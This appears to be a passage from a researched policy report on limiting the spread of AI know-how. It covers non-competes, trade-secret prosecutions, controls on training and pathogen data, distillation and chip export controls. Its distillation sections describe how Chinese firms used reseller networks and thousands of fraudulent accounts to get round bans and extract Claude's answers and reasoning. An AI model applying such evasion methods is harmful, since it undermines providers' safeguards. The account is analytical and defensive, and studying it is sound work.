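The best-known evidence on non-competes comes from Michigan, which had banned them since 1905. In 1985 the state passed a new competition law and repealed several old ones, apparently without noticing that the ban was among them. This let employers enforce non-competes. No one had campaigned for the change, so it probably wasn't a response to trends in the job market.

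Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow inventors' careers. They counted a job change when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies. They compared how job mobility changed in Michigan after 1985 with how it changed over the same period in states that still refused to enforce non-competes, adjusting for the ups and downs of the car industry. Job changes by Michigan inventors fell by about 8% relative to those in the other states. The drop was sharper for specialists in narrow technical fields, whose skills were useful to fewer employers.

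Suppose a rival can learn a method only by hiring someone who knows it, and this takes a year on average. If 8% fewer people change jobs, the wait grows to about 13 months. The 8% figure from Michigan is an average across inventors who had signed non-competes and those who hadn't, so a non-compete may hold a particular person for much longer. But the patent data leave out people who never patented anything, and inventors in 1980s Michigan may not have behaved like today's AI researchers, whom rival companies can afford to pay while they sit out a non-compete.

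Non-competes also pushed inventors from Michigan to states that didn't enforce the clauses, especially the inventors who collaborated most and did the most influential work. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industries, and that those who did earned less, probably because their old skills were less useful in the new industry. Fewer workers moved into new kinds of jobs.

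Enforcing noncompete agreements also seems to reduce invention. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei studied changes in many states' laws between 1991 and 2014 and estimated that a typical increase in enforceability reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the next ten years. They found signs that innovation itself fell, although companies may also have patented less because they relied more on secrecy.

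Employers argue that they will invest less in research and training if staff can take the results to a competitor. Some evidence supports this. The economist Jessica Jeffers found that established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more when non-competes became easier to enforce, though fewer people started new companies. Balan (2021), a Federal Trade Commission employee writing in a personal capacity, concludes that the benefits of non-competes are probably too small for a ban on them to do major economic damage.

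Non-competes look like a poor policy for a government that wants to stay ahead of foreign rivals. They delay the spread of know-how among domestic companies, which may not be the spread the government wanted to prevent, and they probably slow those companies' research.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software for its supercomputing data centers. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied text from internal documents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that the secrets in them included the design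 of Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

Ding had meanwhile founded a company in Shanghai and was telling investors that it could copy Google's technology. While he was in China, a former intern scanned Ding's badge at Google's offices so that he appeared to be at work. Google locked him out of its network in late 2023 after hearing that he had given a public presentation to investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

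| Event | Time since the last upload |
|---|---|
| Google locks Ding out | About 8 months |
| Prosecutors first charge him | 11 months |
| A jury convicts him | 33 months |
| A judge sentences him | 41 months |

The jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. Prosecutors' evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from autumn 2023, months after the uploads. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The government is appealing the acquittals.

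We don't know that anyone used Google's secrets. Ding's lawyer said that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them, and the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If Ding's company never built anything with the documents, that may be because Google and the FBI caught him in time, or because he lacked the skill. The conviction came too late to matter. A secret that lasts eight months on average has less than a 2% chance of lasting 33 months, though chip designs may stay useful longer than training tricks.

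Prosecutors can move faster when a company catches someone early. The FBI arrested the suspect in the OpenAI recording case nine days after staff found the device. But Ding had access to the documents as part of his job, and his lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable steps to keep them secret because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. The jury disagreed, but the argument gives companies a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to share secrets with fewer people.

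### xAI's two lawsuits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, acted much faster against Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. It accused him of uploading confidential files to a personal account on July 25, 2025, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. xAI sued on August 28, and Judge Rita Lin issued an emergency order five days later, 39 days after the alleged upload.

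The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. The judge let him object to parts of the order that might force him to incriminate himself, because federal prosecutors were also investigating him. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never started work there.

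The order probably came in time to keep Li from using the files at OpenAI. It could not have stopped him from sending a copy to someone else during those 39 days, though nothing published suggests that he did. The order also kept him from working for a competitor, a restriction California normally forbids. The judge could impose it because xAI had evidence about particular files. If Li had left with only his memory, xAI would have had a much weaker case.

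xAI's suit against OpenAI failed. Eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and xAI accused it of encouraging them to bring secrets. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. She dismissed a revised version for good on June 15. xAI had portrayed job-interview questions about Li's past projects as an attempt to get secrets. Lin called such questions a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reports.

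xAI's quick success against Li had weakened its case against OpenAI. Because he never worked there, xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used anything he took.

Even if Li had joined OpenAI, xAI would have struggled to prove that its code had improved a rival's model. Sarah Tishler, the lawyer who wrote Beck Reed Riden's analysis, contrasts this with an earlier case involving the self-driving car company WeRide. A former WeRide executive started a competitor, which demonstrated advanced driving just ten weeks after another employee left WeRide to join it. An expert said nobody could have developed the technology independently so fast, and the court ordered the competitor to stop using WeRide's secrets while the case continued. But AI companies release better models so often that a sudden improvement proves little, and several of them may have found the same method independently.

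### Could a safety policy rely on these tools?

Employers decide whether to use contracts and civil suits, and they use them to protect their profits. A company can waive a non-compete, sell a secret or publish it, as DeepSeek did with its recipe. Employers also have little reason to sue over a leak that endangers the public if it doesn't lose them money.

A government could, for example, require companies to give six months of paid leave to the few dozen people who know exactly how a dangerous method works when they quit. If each earned $2 million a year and 20 left annually, the leave would cost $20 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. The requirement would need California to change its law or Congress to override it. Companies can't get the same result by agreeing not to hire one another's staff. The Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and other technology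 companies over such agreements in 2010, and employees later won a $415 million settlement.

The larger problem is that courts act after someone has taken the knowledge. A judge can order an engineer to delete files, but the engineer may still remember what was in them. Fear of punishment may deter others, though a sentence of less than a year might not worry someone who hopes to make a fortune from a new company.

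American courts also have little power over an engineer who has moved to Beijing and owns nothing in the United States. Since 2023 the government has been able to sanction foreigners who benefit from serious trade-secret theft. It first did so in February 2026, against a Russian and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). In October it sanctioned Ding's Shanghai company, along with a startup program that had invested in the company and three related firms, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). This may make investors more careful about funding similar companies, but the sanctions came three and a half years after Ding's last upload.

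### Paying experts to stay out of risky work

A government that can't forbid experts to work for a dangerous project could try to outbid it. The main precedent dates from the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left thousands of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons scientists with little or no pay. Western governments feared that some would go to work for Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Tens of thousands took part in its projects.

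There is some evidence that Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to work in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists and reported in 2005 that about 20% would consider it. Those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But the grants may have gone to scientists who were already less inclined to leave, and what people say in a survey can differ from what they do. The International Atomic Energy Agency later reported that a foreign expert with a career in another country's nuclear weapons program had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.

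The money often went to people it was not meant for. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US government spending, reviewed a related Department of Energy program and found that more than half of the scientists in the projects it examined had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. A program that paid AI researchers would have the same problem, because officials would have to decide who knew enough to be dangerous. Generous payments might also lead some people to learn risky work so they could be paid to stop.

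It is also much harder to outbid other employers for AI researchers. A modest grant meant a great deal to a Russian physicist who hadn't received a salary for months, whereas Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. Paying 500 critical people $10 million each would cost $5 billion a year. A rich government could afford that, but companies could raise their offers or train replacements.

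The Soviet precedent would fit better if a treaty had already eliminated most AI jobs. Companies that obeyed the treaty would no longer compete for thousands of experts who needed work. A government could then hire those experts for safety research or medical applications at ordinary professional salaries, as the Moscow center did for civilian science. The government would still have to outbid any secret project, although such a project could not advertise its jobs.

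## Can access to training data be controlled?

A rival that can't hire an engineer may still be able to get the data used to train the engineer's model. Whether anyone can prevent this depends mostly on how many copies of the data already exist and who holds them.

Public web text is the hardest kind of training data to control. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has collected web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Many website owners now block the programs that collect pages. This protects only pages that nobody has copied yet, though the existing copies slowly go out of date.

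Owners of private data have more control, because they can keep it to themselves or license it to chosen customers. In 2024, Reddit reportedly agreed to sell Google access to its users' posts for about $60 million a year. A license can forbid resale, but the owner may sell the same data to several competing developers, and it can leak from any of them.

Sensitive scientific data usually starts out in a few laboratories, because producing it takes equipment and skill. Scientists normally publish it, but until they do, a funder or government can set conditions on who sees it.

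Access to the outputs of AI models is hard to control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse customers access, but it makes its money by selling that access. If the company publishes the weights, it can no longer limit who collects outputs or how many they collect.

Controls on training data work best before the first release, when a government has to deal with only one laboratory. Suppose 200 laboratories have downloaded a dataset and a government asks them all to delete it. If each is independently 99% likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is only about 13%.

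### Laws on bulk personal data

The broadest American restriction on exporting data is a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025. It limits transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, or to companies and people closely tied to them. The rule bans some transactions, such as selling the data, and allows others, such as hiring a Chinese software supplier, only if the American company takes security precautions.

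The rule applies only above certain amounts, except for data about the government. For human genomes, the threshold is more than 100 Americans in twelve months. Suppose a company sells a laboratory in Shanghai the genomes of 60 Americans in March and another 50 in October. Neither sale exceeds the threshold alone, but together they cover 110 people, so the October sale is illegal. Removing the people's names makes no difference. For ordinary health records, the threshold is 10,000 people.

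These numbers make sense for preventing espionage, since a foreign agency could learn a lot from the medical records of a few thousand soldiers. They have little to do with how much data AI developers need. President Biden's 2024 order behind the rule was mainly meant to prevent spying, blackmail and the tracking of individuals, though it also mentioned that hostile countries could use such data to improve their AI. A company can still sell a Chinese developer a billion words of expert-written programming exercises, because they contain no sensitive personal data.

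In April 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access databases, which hold genetic and health information about research volunteers. That year it also told researchers not to share generative AI models trained on its controlled genetic data, because such models can sometimes reproduce the data. This is closer to a rule about AI, but its purpose is to protect the volunteers' privacy.

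Neither measure was designed to slow AI, and neither is likely to slow it much. A Chinese company building medical software loses access to some American records, but it can look for others in China, which has 1.4 billion people. China also restricts foreigners' access to its citizens' genetic data.

### Dangerous biological data

Biologists have proposed a control that does target AI capabilities. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data about viruses and other pathogens by how much it might help an AI model design something that could start a pandemic.

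| Level | Kind of data, in general terms | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open to everyone |
| 1 | Basic data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use and download limits |
| 2 | Data on the behavior of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Data on the behavior of viruses that infect people | Approved uses, in a secure computing environment |
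| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than those found in nature | Users screened in advance, in a secure computing environment |

Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's leaders, discussed it on *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to the episode's summary, the proposal would restrict an estimated 1% of biological data.

In a secure environment of this kind, researchers send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and someone checks the results before they leave. At the highest levels, a model trained on the data would have to stay inside too. OpenSAFELY in England already lets scientists study health records this way, but such systems have not had to support large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a secure environment that small laboratories could afford to use.

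There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. Developers left certain virus data out of the training of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2. ESM3 then did noticeably worse on tests about viruses, and Evo 2 did poorly on tests about viruses that infect people.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels rest on an untested assumption. They expect the most dangerous abilities to require data from experiments that measure what a virus does, because its genetic sequence alone isn't enough to predict how it behaves in a living body. But several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from the large sequence collections already public, the levels would need to change.

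The proposal covers only newly created data, since governments can't recall what scientists have already published. It would therefore have little effect at first, but more as laboratories run larger experiments. It would also have to cover private companies, whereas many American research rules apply only to laboratories with government grants. Other countries with major biology laboratories would need similar rules, or the same data could appear there.

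Access controls could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, examines how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but officials would have to do this within days to avoid delaying vaccines and tests. The NIH's existing committees can take months to decide who may see genetic data.

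### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also remove dangerous material from its own training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full data and the others on versions with much of the risky biology removed.

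The team's filter first searched documents for listed terms such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small AI model could then check the rest for documents to remove. In the strictest version, the team skipped this second check and removed every document flagged by the first, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

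The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is related to weapons research but is not itself dangerous. They found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tried a version in which a model could not compare the choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects and everyday reasoning did not noticeably fall.

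The gaps in the models' knowledge also lasted longer than expected. They persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as models protected by earlier methods withstood. This matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can modify it.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information it finds in a document while answering a question, and none of the team's defenses worked in every test. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for general behavior, such as producing abusive language. The models were small, weren't trained as chatbots and answered only test questions, so the results provide little evidence about whether a filtered model could help someone carry out an experiment.

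More recent work suggests that filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Even that model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

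Filtering training data restrains only the developer that does it, since another developer can train on the full data. It works better if the filtered-out data is also hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and questions for their tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect truly dangerous material to be even harder to assemble. Combining filtered open-weight models with restrictions on pathogen data could therefore be much more effective than either measure alone.

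### How a model's answers become training data

Distillation is the main way that developers get valuable data from a competitor without its permission. The developer writes a large number of questions, sends them to the stronger model (the "teacher") and saves the answers. It discards the poor ones and trains its own model (the "student") to produce the rest. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

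L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given everything before it. If the student thinks the teacher's next word has a 10% chance, that word adds about 2.3 to L. After enough training to raise the chance to 50%, it adds only 0.7. This is the same procedure developers use for ordinary text, so a company that can train a language model already has the tools for distillation.

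A small set of one model's answers can help train another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen.

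Besides answering questions, the teacher model can grade the student model's attempts, write out the reasoning behind an answer, or create new practice problems. Companies routinely distill their own models this way to make smaller, cheaper versions.

### The campaigns against American models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that generated more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

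| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that controlled large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The campaigns stood out only when Anthropic compared accounts and found thousands of similar requests aimed at the same few skills.

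Anthropic says it traced some of the traffic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model. MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

Exposing the campaigns did not stop them. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. That is about nine times as many as the three earlier companies made together.

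The NSA, CISA and FBI issued a formal US government warning in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said the six had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn with one another, and subtly change their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

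Some details in the warning are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later update, but not for the original R1.

### Is distillation illegal?

No law specifically forbids distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, so a customer who does this may be breaking a contract. But it is difficult to sue a customer that is hidden behind a reseller and has its money in China. Copyright law is unlikely to help either, because in the United States it doesn't protect text without a human author.

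Trade-secret law is less clear. As Tishler explains in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026), a distiller could argue that it only studied a competitor's product, which the law allows. The model's owner could reply that it never sold the model, only answers from it, and that the distiller broke the terms of sale.

The closest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website in four days. An appeals court held that collecting this much data by machine could be improper even though each quote was public. A judge might reason the same way about 13 million answers from Claude, but Tishler knew of no published decision on distillation as of May 2026.

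Even with a favorable precedent, a company would have to prove what a rival did with its model's answers. Developers also query competitors' models to check how good their own are, and to an outsider this can look the same as distillation. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. Strict rules against distillation might also restrict the American companies that want them.

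The US government has relied mostly on warnings and diplomacy. In April the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation and, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, planned to share information about it with American companies. AsiaOne reports that American officials raised the matter in July with Chinese regulators, who defended distillation as a normal technique and made no firm promises. The government could also put the Chinese companies involved on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell them, but it had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

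### What companies can do to their own models

Technical defenses have achieved more than the law so far. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

Anthropic concentrated on hiding Claude's reasoning, the text that the model writes before it answers. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of one Claude model solved 80.4% of the problems in a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report (许, 2026). Hiding the details makes the copy worse, but a student that sees only summaries still does well. We can't tell how much of the improvement was lost without the student's score before distillation.

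Anthropic also limited what new accounts can do with earlier parts of a conversation and added a filter that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. Accounts that keep trying face lower usage limits and must pay for blocked requests.

A 90% reduction might not be enough. MiniMax may have drawn 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 90% cut would have left 10 billion, still more than the roughly 4 billion needed to distill DeepSeek's R1, while a 99% cut would have left 1 billion. Anthropic also can't count what it fails to detect, so the true reduction may be smaller than it measures.

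Defenses against distillation also burden honest customers. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, but a service with 100 million requests a day could block up to 100,000 of them by mistake. Some developers had to rewrite their software. Anthropic also turned away distillers who would have bought trillions of tokens. A company that cares only about this year's revenue would rather keep such customers, and distillers can move to whichever good model has the weakest defenses.

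A developer cannot prevent distillation by checking users' accounts if anyone can download the model. One example is OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, an openly downloadable model that is on the American agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled.

Early signs suggest that the defenses are slowing at least one company. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that Z.AI did not release GLM-5.5 in November as planned. An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year, so the delay from this cause may be only a month or two. Meanwhile, it released GLM-5.4, an improved version of a smaller model, and said it performed as well as models three or four times as large.

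### How much do rivals depend on distillation?

The three security agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and an American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the companies had narrowed the gap. But two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The figures for DeepSeek partly support its defenders. If its exchanges with Claude were as long as MiniMax's appear to have been, the 150,000 that Anthropic found would have produced about 1.2 billion tokens. That is less than a third of what Epoch AI thinks distilling R1 would require. But DeepSeek may have collected much more from other companies, or from accounts that nobody identified.

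DeepSeek's published method is better evidence. R1-Zero, the early version of R1, made its large gains in mathematics without copying worked solutions from another model, and other developers have since had similar results with the same approach. The model that R1-Zero started from may have had some help from OpenAI's models, since DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it trained on included answers they wrote. Developers can pick up such data by collecting web pages, without running a secret campaign to get it.

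MiniMax looks more dependent on Claude. It redirected half its requests within a day of a new release, which it probably wouldn't have done unless the answers were important to its work. But even in this case distillation can't explain everything, because Epoch AI found that MiniMax also spent heavily on its own experiments.

Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports, and argues that the Chinese companies' success does not show that the limits have failed, because it depends in significant part on distillation. Chinese developers want investors and customers to see them as inventors.

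Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicts that models built on distillation will prove fragile as American defenses improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The October defenses offer a rough test of his prediction. If distillation was the main reason for the Chinese companies' progress, their lag should grow well beyond the current three months or so during 2027. Models released in late 2026 are weak evidence, because their developers could have collected the data before the defenses improved. New American limits on chips will also make the result harder to interpret.

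### Can developers make their own data?

A developer that loses access to other people's data can try to generate its own. In the simplest version, one model generates the training text for the next. But Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the unfiltered output of earlier models get worse, because errors build up and rare information disappears.

Reliably checking the answers prevents much of this. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem 10% of the time. If it tries each problem 20 times, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A program can run the solutions and keep only the ones that work. This gives the developer good training data without people writing it or a rival supplying it. DeepSeek trained R1 on the same principle, but R1 also learned from its wrong answers.

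Learning through practice takes computing power, and it works only if the model is already fairly good. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has about a 2% chance of solving it in 20. A few good examples from a stronger model could raise the success rate enough for practice to work. Distillation is therefore most valuable at the start, and blocking it may delay a developer without stopping its later progress.

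Good problems are also scarcer than they may seem. Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check, but a useful coding exercise may need realistic software, a clear goal and tests that the model can't cheat. The Chinese companies used Claude partly to produce tens of thousands of such tasks. Developers still pay suppliers like Surge AI for this kind of data, presumably because their own models can't yet produce everything they need. That may change as the models get better at writing problems.

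Data that AI companies make themselves weakens some controls much more than others. It could eventually replace a lot of licensed text and many stolen answers in mathematics and programming, but not feedback from a company's own users.

Synthetic data is also a poor substitute for experiments on pathogens. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but finding out how a virus behaves in an animal often requires a laboratory experiment. Without that experiment, there is nothing to check a model's made-up results against. Controls on new biological data are therefore more likely to last than controls on exercises or model outputs, unless AI models learn to predict experimental results accurately from data that is already public.

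## How do these measures compare with controls on computing hardware?

A developer that can no longer collect answers from a rival's model can make its own training data, but only if it has enough chips. Governments have also tried harder to restrict chips than methods, people or data. The United States has limited sales of AI chips to China since 2022, so we have about four years of experience with chip controls to use in comparing them with the other measures.

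### What makes chips easier to control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips have several properties that make them easier to regulate than other inputs. They are detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data center that can cover several football fields and needs a lot of power and cooling. They are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and measure their speed.

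The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. When the paper came out, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing the main type of AI chip.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties, but did not rate data, algorithms or talent high on any of them. Anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy it for almost nothing, even if the author later takes it down. But while one company is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it.

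The table below applies the same four tests to policies and adds durability and reversibility. Reversibility is how easily a government or company can regain control after a failure, such as a leak or a smuggled shipment. The entries are rough judgments.

| | Company secrecy | Limits on publication | Rules on people | Data controls | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Low | High, but too late | Medium | Low | High for large clusters |
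| Excludability | Medium | Low | Medium | Low once copied | High |
| Quantifiability | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Concentration | Medium | Low | Medium | Low for web text, high for new pathogen data | High |
| Durability | Weeks to years | Months to years | Unmeasured | None for public text, perhaps years for new experiments | Years, but weakening |
| Reversibility | Very low | Very low | Low | Very low | Medium |

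Violations of these measures and of hardware controls differ in how easily they can be detected. A company may never find out that an employee has described a secret method to a friend. A breach of a publication ban is easy to notice, but it also reveals the method to rivals. Border officials can see who is leaving the country but not what that person knows. Copying data usually leaves no trace that its owner can see, although distillation leaves records on the model company's servers. Large data centers are hard to hide, but MIRI's researchers doubt that intelligence agencies could reliably find clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer.

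A company can limit knowledge of a method to 20 employees, but it can't stop outsiders from discovering it. A publication ban is worse at restricting access because it doesn't bind foreign researchers. Visa rules keep people out of one country's laboratories, but those people can often learn the same things elsewhere.

Officials can count the genomes in a database or the tokens in a dataset, although the totals are a poor measure of quality. A researcher's knowledge is much harder to measure. Sastry and colleagues point out that citation counts, for example, favor older scientists. They add that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what governments can do to control talent.

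The best secrets and the most skilled people are concentrated in fairly few companies, so those columns are rated medium. But almost any capable researcher anywhere could publish a useful method. Countless people already have copies of web text, while only a few laboratories can do the experiments that produce the most sensitive pathogen data.

Some methods stay secret longer than others because they are much harder to rediscover. GCHQ had public-key encryption to itself for about four years, but OpenAI's method for training reasoning models became public about four months after the company previewed o1. Nobody has measured how long visa and travel rules delay a rival's AI work.

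The spread of chips is easier to reverse than the spread of talent, know-how or data because chips are physical objects. A government can't make people forget a method, but it can seize a smuggled chip if it finds it, and even a chip it never finds will eventually wear out or become obsolete.

### How well have chip controls worked?

The properties of chips make control possible, but governments still have to design the controls well. In October 2022 the United States limited the processing power and data exchange speed of chips that companies could sell to China without a license. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, which exchanged data more slowly and was legal to sell in China until the United States tightened the limits a year later. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

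Smugglers have brought more powerful chips into China. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached the country illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about where chips go after the first sale. Barnett notes that smuggled chips often lack the financial and shipping records that investigators would use to trace them.

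Chinese companies could also use advanced chips legally by renting time on them in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials were studying this practice in August, after Moonshot's model Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then released a rule, written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, to restrict such rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing limits. It took effect on November 19, 2026.

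The rule applies to the chips rather than to the rental service. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A data center that already has the chips also needs a license before it starts renting that much computing power to such companies.

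BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the speeds MIRI assumed for its treaty, that many chips would take about nine weeks to do as many calculations as DeepSeek used for R1. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies some useful computing power.

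A company might try to rent a smaller amount of computing capacity from each of several data centers. BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centers, which share work over a network, but it would have to notice that apparently separate sites were training one model. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there might divert them. American companies in those countries can qualify for an exemption. Data centers that were already renting large amounts to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

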